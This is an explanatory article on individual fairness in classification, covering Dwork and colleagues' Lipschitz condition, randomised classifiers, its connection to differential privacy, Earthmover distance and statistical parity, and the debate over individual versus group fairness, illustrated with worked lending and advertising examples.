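Without the rule, the lender approves only *x*. With it, the chances of *x* and *y* can differ by at most 0.1, so giving *x* a good chance requires giving *y* nearly the same chance. Raising both by 0.1 is still worthwhile, since it gains 0.1 on *x* and loses 0.05 on *y*. Once *x* reaches 0.4 and *y* reaches 0.3, any further increase would require raising *z* too. Raising all three by 0.1 would gain 0.1 and lose 0.25, so the lender keeps *x* at 0.4 and *y* at 0.3, for an expected value of 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25.

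If the lender lost only 0.4 by approving *z*, it would gain by raising all three applicants' chances of approval. The best chances would then be 1, 0.9 and 0.6, with an expected value of 0.31. The rule's effect on each applicant therefore depends on the metric and on how the lender values all the other applicants.

The distance of 0.4 between *x* and *z* makes no difference here, because each of them must be treated similarly to *y*, which already keeps their chances within 0.1 + 0.3 of each other. If a regulator raised that distance to 0.9, the solution would stay the same. Dwork and colleagues do not strictly require the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two people is never longer than a detour through a third, but the chain of comparisons has much the same effect.

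### Why the classifier has to be random

A classifier without randomness always gives the same person the same outcome. The total variation distance between two people's outcomes is then 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so any two people less than 1 apart under the similarity metric must receive the same outcome. In the lending example, the lender could only approve all three applicants (worth −1.5) or none (worth 0). A lender that approves everybody with a credit score of at least 600 gives opposite outcomes to people with scores of 599 and 600. With a random classifier, the chance of approval can rise gradually with the score.

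People may object that a lottery does not feel fair. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) note in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that the same person may receive different results on different occasions. People could also exploit the randomness by applying repeatedly. If the lender made a fresh draw each time, *x* would have a 92 percent chance of at least one approval in five applications.

Similar chances do not guarantee similar results, either. If the lender makes a separate draw for each applicant, *x* and *y* will receive different decisions 46 percent of the time, although their chances differ by only 10 points. Wu and colleagues analyse a simple remedy: draw one random number between 0 and 1 and approve everybody whose chance is at least that number. Then *x* and *y* receive different decisions only when the number falls between their chances of 0.3 and 0.4, which happens 10 percent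 of the time. The lender can also reuse the number for later applications, so that reapplying does not help.

However, the total number of approvals becomes less predictable. If a thousand applicants each had a 40 percent chance, a single draw would approve all of them or none. Wu and colleagues therefore devised an intermediate method that keeps the totals close to their expected values and loses only a little fairness.

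Some randomness over many possible rules is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues proved that when applicants can vary continuously, drawing at random from a finite collection of non-random rules cannot satisfy the condition exactly, unless every rule treats everybody the same. With a hundred rules to draw from, some pair of almost identical applicants will have chances differing by about a percentage point or more. A lender could reduce this gap by using a finer threshold, so the problem is small in practice.

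### The data owner and the vendor

Dwork and colleagues do not trust the vendor, their term for the company that wants to classify people, so they assign the classification to a trusted data owner, which holds the personal data and runs the linear program. The vendor can submit a loss function expressing its beliefs about who should get which outcome, but it receives only the outcomes. In the credit-card case, the tracking network x+1 would be the data owner and Capital One would be the vendor. x+1 would assign visitors to categories at random, with probabilities that satisfy the fairness condition, and Capital One would decide which card to show to each category.

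The guarantee holds whatever the vendor does with the categories. In the earlier example, one visitor's chances of being placed in the three categories were 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the other's were 40, 30 and 30 percent. If the bank shows its best card only to the first category, their chances of seeing it differ by 10 points. If it shows the card to the first and third categories, both visitors have a 70 percent chance. If it shows the card to a random half of the people in the first category, the gap is 5 points. No scheme can make the gap larger than 10 points, because that was the largest gap for any set of categories. A regulator who has checked the data owner's classifier therefore does not need to inspect the vendor's.

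This holds only if the vendor learns nothing else about the visitor. The real message to Capital One's page also contained Thomas Burney's town and income level, and a bank could use these to sort people by itself.

Other systems that handle the same people can also undo the guarantee. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) considers two advertisers competing for one space on a web page. Suppose a job advertiser bids for each of two equally qualified people with a probability of 0.8. A seller of household goods, who always wins when both bid, bids for the first person with a probability of 0.9 and the second with a probability of 0.1, because they differ in how likely they are to buy. Each advertiser is fair by the metric for its own task, but the first person sees the job advertisement 8 percent of the time and the second sees it 72 percent of the time. The paper's remedy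 is to choose one advertiser at random before looking at the person, and then run only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, both people see the job advertisement 40 percent of the time.

Decisions made in stages cause a similar problem. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. The company might give similar candidates similar chances of joining a team, but nearly always put minority candidates alongside a more qualified colleague. Whether it does this maliciously or to give them mentors, they are seldom promoted, even though each stage looks fair when checked separately. This happens because promotion depends on who else is on the team, not just on whether a candidate was hired.

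### How the condition blocks proxies

Suppose two applicants have the same income and repayment record but live in different neighbourhoods, and the metric ignores neighbourhood. Their distance is 0, so they must have the same chance of a loan. The lender cannot avoid this by using their browsing history as a proxy for neighbourhood, because the condition applies to the final probabilities, whatever data went into them. For the same reason, a combination of a hundred weak proxies cannot give the applicants different chances, even if nobody has noticed the proxies.

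In the earlier lending example, the neighbourhood flag preserved 7.2 points of a 20-point gap after the lender deleted the group column. The applicants did not differ in any other relevant way, so a metric that excluded both group and neighbourhood would put them all at distance 0. Every classifier satisfying the condition would then give them the same chance of approval, and the gap would be zero.

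Dwork and colleagues say that the condition also prevents what they call reverse tokenism. For example, a bank might refuse one obviously excellent applicant from the majority so that it can point to this person whenever a minority applicant complains of discrimination. Under the condition, the bank would have to give similarly low chances to everyone who closely resembles that applicant, so it would probably lose other good customers too.

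The protection depends on how good the metric is. If the metric places people from different neighbourhoods far apart, the condition permits redlining. The metric can also use information that the classifier lacks. Dwork and colleagues note that this allows an auditor to certify a classifier as fair, or detect that it is unfair, even when fairness depends on that information. For example, an auditor with data on race could check the classifier of a lender that does not have that data.

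### Ratios instead of differences

Total variation distance treats the gap between a 50 and a 51 percent chance the same as the gap between 0.1 and 1.1 percent, although the second is an elevenfold difference. It also requires a metric scaled so that very different people are close to 1 apart. Dwork and colleagues suggest an alternative, the relative ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") distance, which compares chances by their ratio. It is calculated by dividing the larger probability by the smaller for each outcome, taking the natural logarithm, and using the largest result. The distance is about 0.02 for approval chances of 50 and 51 percent, and 2.4 for chances of 0.1 and 1.1 percent.

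With this distance, the probability of each outcome *a* for *x* must be at most *e*^*d*(*x*, *y*) times its probability for *y*. The constraint is still linear because *d*(*x*, *y*) is a fixed number. Two people must have nearly equal chances if their distance is much less than 1, but can be treated very differently if it is much more than 1. The result about later processing also holds.

For the same metric, the ratio version is stricter. With the distances in the lending example, the lender would do best to refuse all three applicants. It could no longer give *z* a zero chance of approval while giving *x* a positive one, because the ratio between them would be infinite. The chance for *z* would have to be at least 67 percent of the chance for *x*, and the expected loss from *z* would then exceed the expected gain from *x*. If all the distances were ten times as large, the best chances would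 be about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.01, with an expected value of 0.57. The distances in a metric therefore mean little without a choice of *D*.

### Differential privacy as a special case

The ratio version comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. The database's curator adds randomness to each answer. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two databases that differ in one protected unit, such as one person's record, the probability of any set of answers may differ by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, where *ε* sets the strength of the protection. If *ε* is 0.1, adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any published answer by at most about 10.5 percent. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use the method, according to NIST, the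 US standards agency.

Dwork and colleagues show that this is their fairness condition applied to databases in place of people:

| Fairness | Differential privacy |
|---|---|
| Person | Database |
| Distance between two people | *ε* times the number of records in which two databases differ |
| Outcome | Published answer |
| Data owner | Curator |
| Vendor | Analyst |

Differential privacy is a special case of the ratio version of the Lipschitz condition, in which the distance between two databases is *ε* times the number of records that differ. If one record differs, the probability of any outcome can change by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*. If ten records differ and *ε* is 0.1, the distance is 1 and the limit is *e*, about 2.7. The fairness condition is more general because it can use any metric, not just one that counts records.

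Privacy researchers have since adopted the same generalisation. *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2024) defines metric privacy so that the permitted ratio grows with the distance between two inputs. When this is used to hide people's locations, nearby places produce almost indistinguishable answers, while distant places may produce quite different ones.

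### The exponential mechanism

The linear program has a constraint for every pair of people, and a million people make about 500 billion pairs. Dwork and colleagues therefore adapted a faster method from differential privacy, the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007.

In this version, the data owner replaces each person with a randomly chosen stand-in from the same population, and the vendor deals with the stand-in. The probability of choosing *y* to stand in for *x* is proportional to *e*^−*d*(*x*, *y*), so it falls quickly with distance, and people are their own most likely stand-ins. The loss is the distance between the person and the stand-in. For the same three applicants, with the larger distances of 1, 3 and 4, the weights for replacing *x* are 1 for *x*, 0.37 for *y* and 0.02 for *z*, which give probabilities of about 72, 27 and 1 percent.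 The average distance between *x* and the stand-in is 0.32.

With these weights, *x* is 2.78 times as likely as *y* to get *x* as the stand-in, slightly above the limit of *e*, or about 2.72, for two people at distance 1. The excess arises because replacing one person with another changes both the weights and their total, by which the data owner divides. *Privacy-Compatibility For General Utility Metrics* (2010) therefore includes a factor of 2 in the mechanism's guarantee. Dwork and colleagues leave it out, but halving the distance in the exponent corrects this. Halving also adds randomness, which raises the average distance for *x* to 0.66.

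How much the vendor loses in a large population depends on how many people are nearby. Suppose people stand one unit apart along a long line, as they might if they differed only in credit score. With the corrected weights, the average distance to the stand-in is about 1.9, whether there are a thousand people or a million. This is because there are only two people at each distance, and the weights shrink so fast with distance that faraway people barely affect the average.

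Dwork and colleagues extend this to any metric with a low doubling dimension, which measures how quickly the number of separate places grows with distance. It is the smallest *k* for which 2^*k* balls of half the radius can always cover a ball of any radius. On a line, two half-length intervals cover an interval, so *k* is 1. In a space with more independent directions, *k* is higher. The number of people within a distance *r* grows roughly like a power of *r*, with an exponent proportional to *k*, while the weights shrink exponentially. The weights eventually shrink faster than the number of people grows, so the average loss stays below a limit that depends on *k* but not on population size. The proof also assumes that no two people are closer than some minimum distance. If some are, the data owner can let one person represent each tight cluster, which slightly reduces accuracy and fairness.

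This result covers a vendor whose loss is the distance to the stand-in. A lender that values two very similar people quite differently, as with *x* and *y*, could lose more. The limit also rises steeply with *k*, at least exponentially in the proof. Dwork and colleagues think many metrics in machine learning have a low doubling dimension, but they note that the space of databases in differential privacy does not.

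No other method can avoid the problem entirely. Dwork and colleagues proved that for every *k* of 2 or more, there are populations, with a doubling dimension proportional to *k*, in which any classifier that satisfies the ratio version has an average loss at least proportional to *k*. The proof is by contradiction. Around a typical person *x*, they find about 4^*k*/10 people within a distance *k* of *x* but well apart from one another. If the average loss were very small, each of these people would receive a stand-in from their own immediate surroundings at least half the time. By the fairness condition, *x* must then have a chance of at least *e*^(−*k*)/2 of receiving a stand-in from each of those places. The places do not overlap, so the chances add up to at least (4/*e*)^*k*/20. Once *k* reaches 8, this total is more than 1, which is impossible.

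Fairness can therefore require more randomness when a metric distinguishes people in more independent ways. If people differ on ten scales like the line above, and the distance between them is the sum of the ten differences, the corrected exponential mechanism has an average loss of about 19, ten times the loss on one scale. Dwork and colleagues left open whether the exponential dependence in their upper limit could be improved in general. Boedihardjo and colleagues have since found the best possible rate for one family of spaces, balls in ordinary geometric spaces where a norm measures distance. In these spaces, the smallest achievable loss for the worst-off input grows in proportion to the dimension until it is as large as the space.

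## When does treating similar people alike also treat groups alike?

The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a classifier may treat any two people, but it places no direct requirement on groups. Whether it also gives groups similar results depends on how far apart the groups are under the similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues worked out this relationship exactly and proposed a different method for groups that are too far apart.

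### What statistical parity achieves

Let *S* be a protected group and *T* another group, such as everybody else. Write *μ_S* for the outcome probabilities of a randomly chosen member of *S*, and *μ_T* for those of a randomly chosen member of *T*. A classifier satisfies statistical parity up to bias *ε* if

*D*(*μ_S*, *μ_T*) ≤ *ε*,

where *D* is the total variation distance, so *ε* limits the gap between the groups' chances of any set of outcomes. A lender that approves 62 percent of *S* and 65 percent of *T* satisfies parity up to a bias of 0.03.

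When *ε* is 0, the outcome does not reveal group membership. If a tenth of the population belongs to *S*, so does a tenth of the people in every category. Anyone who sees only the outcomes therefore cannot exploit redundant encoding in the data. In the credit-card case, x+1's data might encode race in many ways, but if its categories satisfied parity, Capital One could not use the categories alone to show one race worse cards on average.

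Even when the bias is small, a rare outcome can reveal which group someone belongs to, contrary to Dwork and colleagues' statement that *ε* also limits how much an outcome reveals about membership. Suppose *S* and *T* are equally large, and one category contains 1 percent of *S* and nobody from *T*. The bias is only 0.01, but everyone in that category belongs to *S*.

### Choosing the wrong members of a group

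Parity restricts only group averages, so a decision-maker can satisfy it with any members of each group. In the earlier talent example, an employer satisfied parity but accidentally chose the wrong minority students. An employer can also choose the wrong students deliberately, which Dwork and colleagues call the self-fulfilling prophecy.

Suppose a firm has 100 majority and 100 minority applicants, with 40 qualified people in each group. It interviews 20 qualified majority applicants and 20 unqualified minority applicants, so an auditor finds that it interviewed 20 percent of each group. The firm then hires only majority candidates, and can cite its interviews as evidence that considering minority candidates wastes time. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky told Dwork and colleagues that firms whose interviews are audited apparently do something similar, inviting enough minority candidates but taking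 less care to invite the best ones.

Even without malice, the firm might pick its 20 minority candidates at random. About eight would then be qualified, so the firm would record a success rate of 40 percent for the minority and 100 percent for the majority, although the groups are equally able. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, list this "laziness" among the drawbacks of parity.

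Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, reply that the interview example applies parity at the wrong stage. An auditor who compared final hiring rates would detect the discrimination. That check works for hiring but not for lending. In lending, approval is the final decision, and the bad record builds up afterwards as unsuitable borrowers default.

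Another answer, from Xu and Strohmer (2024) in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, is to require the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity, which would have to select carefully in every group. But someone must then enforce accuracy as well as parity, because a vendor that wants to build a case against a group will accept some losses to do so. The Lipschitz condition prevents the scheme directly. If qualified applicants from both groups are close under the metric, a firm that interviews the majority's qualified applicants must give the minority's nearly the same chance.

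### Parity for a group does not protect its subgroups

A vendor can also exploit differences within a group. Suppose an advertiser shows a product to equal numbers of people from *S* and *T*, but picks members of *S* who are likely to want it and members of *T* who are not. If 30 percent of those from *S* and 1 percent of those from *T* click on the advertisement, about 97 percent of the people who click belong to *S*. A click therefore reveals group membership almost perfectly, even though parity held for seeing the advertisement. Dwork and colleagues call this problem subset targeting, and Xu and Strohmer accept that optimising accuracy does not solve it.

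Dwork and colleagues give a more serious example involving HIV and AIDS, the most advanced stage of HIV infection. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 are HIV-positive, and five of them have AIDS. Parity applies between HIV-positive people and everyone else, and an advertiser especially wants to reach people with AIDS. The data owner can put all five in one category with 495 of the 9,900 people without HIV. The category then contains 5 percent of each group, so parity holds. But if the advertiser shows its advertisement to this category, everyone with AIDS sees it, compared with 5 percent of the whole population.

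A company can also use the same category to exclude people with AIDS. If it refuses to deal with anyone in the category, it turns away every person with AIDS and loses only 5 percent of its HIV-negative customers.

Requiring parity for people with AIDS as well would stop this particular scheme, but the number of subgroups grows quickly. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) mentions social surveys with six options for religion, seven for race and 20 for country of origin, which already make 840 combinations. Many of these would contain too few people to measure a rate reliably. Dwork and colleagues suggested that, with a suitable metric, the Lipschitz condition might hide sensitive information better, but they left the question open.

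### Earthmover distance

To find out when the Lipschitz condition produces parity by itself, Dwork and colleagues measured the distance between whole groups. Imagine each group as a pile of earth spread over the positions that its members occupy under the metric. The Earthmover distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels. Formally, it is the minimum of

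Σ *h*(*x*, *y*) *d*(*x*, *y*), summed over all pairs of positions,

where *h*(*x*, *y*) is the share moved from *x* to *y*. These shares cannot be negative. The amounts leaving each position must add up to the share of *S* there, and the amounts arriving must add up to the share of *T* there.

Suppose people score 0, 0.5 or 1 for creditworthiness, and the distance between two people is the difference between their scores.

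| Position | Share of *S* | Share of *T* | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 1 |
| Approval rate | 35% | 65% | |

Turning the first group's shares into the second's requires moving 30 percent of *S* from 0 to 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Moving 30 percent from 0 to 0.5 and another 30 percent from 0.5 to 1 gives the same total, 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3.

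The last column shows a lender that approves each person with a probability equal to their position. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, since two people's chances differ by the distance between them. The lender approves 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 35 percent of *S* and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 65 percent of *T*. The gap of 30 percentage points equals the Earthmover distance, and no classifier that satisfies the condition can have a larger gap.

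Dwork and colleagues proved that if *d* is a metric and no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest group difference that the Lipschitz condition allows equals the Earthmover distance between the groups.

One half of the proof needs only the fact that any plan for moving the earth pairs members of *S* with members of *T*. Within each pair, the chances of approval differ by at most the distance between the two people. The gap between the groups is the average of these differences, so it cannot exceed the average distance within pairs, which is how far the plan moves the earth on average. In the example, the plan with the smallest average distance pairs 70 percent of *S* with people at the same position and 30 percent with people 1 away, so the gap is at most 0.3.

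The other half of the proof uses linear programming duality to show that some classifier reaches the limit. Every linear program has a dual, in which each constraint of the original becomes an unknown. Finding the largest group gap is a linear program whose unknowns are people's chances of approval, with constraints for each pair of people. In the dual, the unknowns are the amounts of earth moved between pairs, and the goal is to minimise the total work. When a linear program has an optimal solution, its dual has the same optimal value, so the largest gap equals the least work.

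The dual takes this simple form only if the original program lets chances rise above 1. This doesn't affect the result when no two people are more than 1 apart, because subtracting the lowest chance from everybody's brings them all between 0 and 1 without changing the gap. With larger distances, the equality can fail. For example, two people 3 apart have an Earthmover distance of 3, but their chances cannot differ by more than 1.

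The theorem also covers decisions with more than two outcomes. An auditor can put all the outcomes that *S* receives more often than the other group does into one class and the rest into another, without changing the gap between the groups.

For the version of the condition that compares ratios of chances, Dwork and colleagues proved only that the Earthmover distance is an upper limit on the gap. The true limit can be much lower, and in the example it is about 12 points.

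A regulator can calculate the Earthmover distance between two groups before any vendor builds a classifier, because it depends only on the metric and how the groups are distributed. If the distance is small, any classifier that treats similar people alike will have approximate parity, whatever the vendor's goal. If it is large, some classifier that meets this condition will have a large gap between the groups, though a particular vendor's may not. For example, a lender that gave every applicant a 50 percent chance of approval would have no gap.

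### When the groups are far apart

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the difficult case with loan advertisements. A group *S* makes up 10 percent of the population, and a metric related to credit scores divides everyone into two clusters. People in the same cluster are very close and people in different clusters are very far apart. In a population of 1,000, their proportions give these numbers:

| | Low-score cluster | High-score cluster |
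|---|---|---|
| Group *S* | 90 | 10 |
| Everybody else (*T*) | 90 | 810 |

If the distance is 0 within a cluster and 1 between clusters, matching *S* to *T* requires moving 80 percent of *S*, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender that advertises its better loan only to the high-score cluster shows it to 10 percent of *S* and 90 percent of *T*, and this difference of 0.8 reaches the limit. Dwork and colleagues comment that this seems fair in one way, because people better able to repay see the more attractive offer.

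If the lender must satisfy parity as well as the Lipschitz condition, it can no longer use the credit score. Let *p* be the chance of seeing the better offer in the low-score cluster and *q* the chance in the high-score cluster. The average chance is 0.9*p* + 0.1*q* for *S* and 0.1*p* + 0.9*q* for *T*. These are equal only if *p* = *q*, so the lender must show everyone the same mixture of offers, whatever it knows about their likelihood of repaying.

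Leaving parity out allows a different abuse. A lender hostile to *S* can replace the ordinary advertisement for the low-score cluster with an offensive one designed to drive customers away. The lender satisfies the Lipschitz condition because it treats everyone in the cluster alike, but it loses 90 percent of *S* and only 10 percent of *T*. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the condition therefore does not prevent every form of discrimination when the metric places the groups far apart.

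### Fair affirmative action

For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose "fair affirmative action", which keeps parity and applies the Lipschitz condition strictly within each group but relaxes it between groups. They add that this also makes sense when distances between members of different groups are less reliable than distances within a group.

The method has two steps:

1. Give each member of *S* a random stand-in from *T*. The probabilities must make the stand-ins as a whole match the make-up of *T* (up to *ε*), and similar members of *S* must have similar chances of each stand-in. Among the assignments that achieve this, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their stand-ins.
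2. Solve the fairness linear program for *T* alone, then give each member of *S* the outcome of their stand-in.

The vendor's losses on *S* still count in the second step. If *μ_x*(*y*) is the probability that *y* stands in for *x*, the new loss for giving outcome *a* to *y* is

*L*′(*y*, *a*) = *L*(*y*, *a*) + Σ *μ_x*(*y*) *L*(*x*, *a*), summed over the members *x* of *S*.

In the loan example, the ten high-score members of *S* receive stand-ins from the high-score cluster. To match *T*, where 90 percent of people have high scores, the 90 low-score members must each have an 8/9 chance of a high-score stand-in. The average distance to the stand-in is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. Suppose the lender advertises the better loan only to high-score members of *T*, and each member of *S* sees the same ad as their stand-in. On average, 90 percent of each group then sees the better offer, including 80 low-score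 members of *S* and 820 high-score people across the two groups. The lender would change this policy only if it lost more than about ten times as much on each of the 80 as it gained on each of the 820.

The classifier satisfies parity up to *ε*, and it satisfies the Lipschitz condition for any two members of the same group. Between a member of *S* and a member of *T*, the condition can fail, and only the average failure is bounded. The largest amount by which the condition fails between a member of *S* and anyone in *T*, averaged over *S*, is at most the average distance to the stand-in.

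That can permit large individual violations. A low-score member of *S* has an 8/9 chance of seeing the better offer, while a low-score member of *T* has no chance, although the distance between them is 0. The violation is 8/9 for 90 percent of *S* and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.8, which equals the limit.

A simpler method that imposed parity and dropped all comparisons between the groups would let the lender show the better loan to the 90 low-score members of *S* and withhold it from the ten high-score members. This would satisfy parity at 90 percent and the Lipschitz condition within each group, even though the lender had picked the wrong people. Keeping the distance to the stand-ins small discourages this, because it matches the strongest members of *S* with strong members of *T*.

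Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the metric. One argument for affirmative action is that measured qualifications understate the potential of people who had fewer resources. On that view, the strongest members of *S* resemble the strongest members of *T*, even if the original metric places them far apart. Dwork and colleagues would therefore look for the metric closest to the original under which the groups have a small Earthmover distance, so that the ordinary Lipschitz condition produces approximate parity. They leave open how to handle several overlapping protected groups.

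### Do individual and group fairness really conflict?

Many researchers think that treating similar people alike can conflict with treating groups alike. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe the two goals as "often mathematically incompatible" in their 2026 review and argue that neither is enough alone. Wu, Blume and Yeung discuss an analysis of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. A single cut-off treats people with equal scores alike but can flag groups at different rates. Setting a separate cut-off for each group can even out those rates, but some people with equal scores are then treated differently. Wu, Blume and Yeung think separate cut-offs may be acceptable when the data are historically biased against a group.

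Xu and Strohmer proved that this conflict arises for adjustments that give the most accurate predictions possible at a given level of parity. The accuracy requirement excludes trivial solutions, such as giving everyone the same prediction. Unless the original predictions already satisfy parity, any such adjustment towards parity violates the Lipschitz condition, even if the condition allows distances to stretch by a large fixed factor. The theorem assumes that the adjustment can handle every prediction for every group.

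Their example of predicting college grades shows why. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the men's predicted grades average 3.0 and the women's 3.4, with the same spread. The most accurate adjustment that gives parity adds 0.2 to each man's prediction and subtracts 0.2 from each woman's. A man and a woman who both had 3.2 now have 3.4 and 3.0. They started at distance 0, so the difference is too large under any stretching factor.

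A looser rule can allow the adjustment. This rule requires people whose original predictions are less than *ε* apart to end up with predictions less than *δ* apart. Xu and Strohmer show that the adjustment satisfies this rule if it moves nobody's prediction by more than (*δ* − *ε*)/2. Here it moves every prediction by 0.2, so the rule allows it when *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.5.

Friedler and colleagues trace the conflict to beliefs about the data. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the available measurements, such as a questionnaire score. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so anyone designing a fairness method must assume something about how the measurements relate to them. One option, "what you see is what you get", is to assume that measured distances between people roughly match the distances between their underlying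 qualities. Another, "we're all equal", is to assume that groups have nearly the same distribution of those qualities, or that a decision-maker should act as if they did.

Each assumption supports a different method. If the measurements are right, treating people with similar measurements similarly is fair, and forcing parity is unfair to the better-qualified group. If the groups are equal and a biased test lowers one group's scores, forcing parity corrects the bias, while treating people with similar scores similarly preserves it. Friedler and colleagues conclude that no method can be right under both assumptions when the groups' measurements differ. They describe the Earthmover theorem as a special case in which both assumptions hold, so individual fairness and parity agree.

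They also classify Dwork and colleagues' work as "what you see is what you get", because without that assumption the true metric can't be known. That label fits a metric taken directly from test scores or credit records, but not one adjusted to correct for disadvantage.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, uses such adjustments to argue that the conflict is only apparent. Suppose a college decides that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. It can impose parity or use a metric that treats a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. Either choice reflects the college's belief that the disparity is unjust.

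A college that blames the disparity on personal choices can also choose between an individual and a group measure. It can compare raw scores, or it can use equal calibration, which requires a predicted chance of success to be equally accurate for both groups. For Binns, the real disagreement is therefore about the causes of the disparity, and people on either side can use individual or group measures.

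This argument is compatible with Xu and Strohmer's theorem, because the theorem assumes a metric that ignores sex and Binns disputes that choice. In the grades example, if the metric instead measures distance after adding 0.2 for men and subtracting 0.2 for women, the man and woman who both had 3.2 are 0.4 apart. Their final predictions are also 0.4 apart, so the adjustment satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Xu and Strohmer describe the disagreement as between similarity within a person's own group and similarity across the whole population.

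Binns argues that individual fairness also generalises about people, since a model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same recorded features. This matters because some people may prefer individual fairness on the grounds that it seems to judge each person separately. Truly individual judgement would need a decision-maker who can consider circumstances that the model leaves out.

Binns's argument works best when a decision-maker attributes a disparity entirely to injustice or entirely to choice, which Binns describes as two ends of a spectrum. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) also removes the conflict by assuming that group differences come from bias in the real world. The conflict returns when a decision-maker attributes the disparity partly to injustice and partly to choice. Suppose the college attributes only 60 of the 100 SAT points to adversity. Its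 adjusted metric leaves the groups 40 points apart on average, so the Lipschitz condition no longer guarantees parity. If the college imposes parity anyway, it must treat differently some applicants that its own metric rates as equal.

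## Who decides which people are similar?

The Lipschitz condition depends on a metric for how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues describe justifying the availability of such a metric as "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. The main objection to fairness through awareness is that choosing the metric may be the whole moral problem, since choosing it means deciding which differences between people should count.

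Dwork and colleagues say the metric should ideally capture the truth about who is similar for the task, or, where nobody knows the truth, the best approximation that society can agree on. They want the metric to be public and open to continual revision, and they expect that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They cite the philosopher John Rawls as a precedent. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) connects the idea to Rawls's picture of people choosing rules together that they know will apply to everyone. If the people subject to an algorithm have agreed on its metric, they have some reason to accept its results.

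Organisations also use metrics already, often without publishing them. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and some colleges combine test scores with grades. Dwork and colleagues want such metrics made public, and they suggest several ways of building new ones:

- **Existing scores.** The distance between two borrowers could be the difference between their credit scores, though a single score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity.
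- **Metric labelling.** Machine learning supplies the distances within the majority. People who know both groups then match each member of the minority to a similar member of the majority, whose distances the minority member takes over. In the earlier talent example, they would match the minority's engineering students with the majority's finance students.
- **Questions to experts.** A panel states the distance between selected pairs of people. Experts are expensive, so Dwork and colleagues asked how few answers would be enough to reconstruct the whole metric approximately.

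### How a careless metric lets proxies back in

Suppose two loan applicants are equally able to repay and differ only in their postcode. An engineer builds a metric from the raw columns of the application form, and the difference in postcode puts the applicants 0.6 apart. The Lipschitz condition then allows a 60-point gap, so the lender can give one applicant an 80 percent chance of approval and the other a 20 percent chance. A metric of ability to repay would put the applicants at distance 0 and allow no gap.

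The same mistake can produce large gaps between groups. In the earlier lending example, a neighbourhood flag marked 20 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. If the metric puts flagged and unflagged people 0.6 apart, the lender can approve 80 percent of unflagged applicants and 20 percent of flagged ones. It then approves 68 percent of A and 32 percent of B. This 36-point gap is larger than the 20-point gap in the lender's old decisions, but an auditor who checked every pair of applicants against the metric would find no violation.

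A similarity measure that seems relevant to the task can still be biased. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, warn that credit scores may encode past discrimination. Cerbone gives the example of a delivery robot that avoids areas with a history of racially biased policing. Treating people as similar because they live in the same area would not remove that bias.

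### Guarantees from a limited sample

Even a perfect metric leaves a practical difficulty, because a lender trains its classifier on past applicants and then uses it on new ones. A classifier can satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair in the training data and break it for other people. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, therefore allow a small failure rate. They require that for two people *x* and *y* drawn at random from the population,

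Pr[ |*h*(*x*) − *h*(*y*)| > *d*(*x*, *y*) + *γ* ] ≤ *α*,

where *h*(*x*) is the chance that *x* is approved. If *γ* is 0.05 and *α* is 0.01, then in at least 99 percent of pairs the two people's chances differ by no more than their distance plus 5 points.

Rothblum and Yona proved that a classifier that meets this requirement on a large enough sample will very probably come close to meeting it in the population, as long as the family of classifiers is not too flexible. In their bound, halving the extra error allowed in either *α* or *γ* quadruples the sample needed. They also found efficient algorithms for linear and logistic models. Requiring perfect fairness, however, can make learning infeasible. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task that has a simple, perfectly fair and perfectly accurate classifier, but on which no efficient method that guarantees perfect fairness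 can do much better than guessing.

Small groups lose protection under the approximate version, as Rothblum and Yona acknowledge. In a population of 10,000, members of a group of 50 appear in just under 1 percent of all pairs. With *α* at 0.01, a classifier could violate the condition in every pair that includes a member of that group. The method also assumes the learner knows the entire metric, so it does not help anyone choose one.

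Kim and colleagues' method needs distances for only a random sample of pairs of people, which a panel of experts could provide. These distances can be noisy if they are right on average, and the metric can take any form, even one too complex to learn. But the method guarantees fairness only on average. For every set of pairs in a chosen collection, the average difference in treatment must be no more than the average distance plus a small tolerance.

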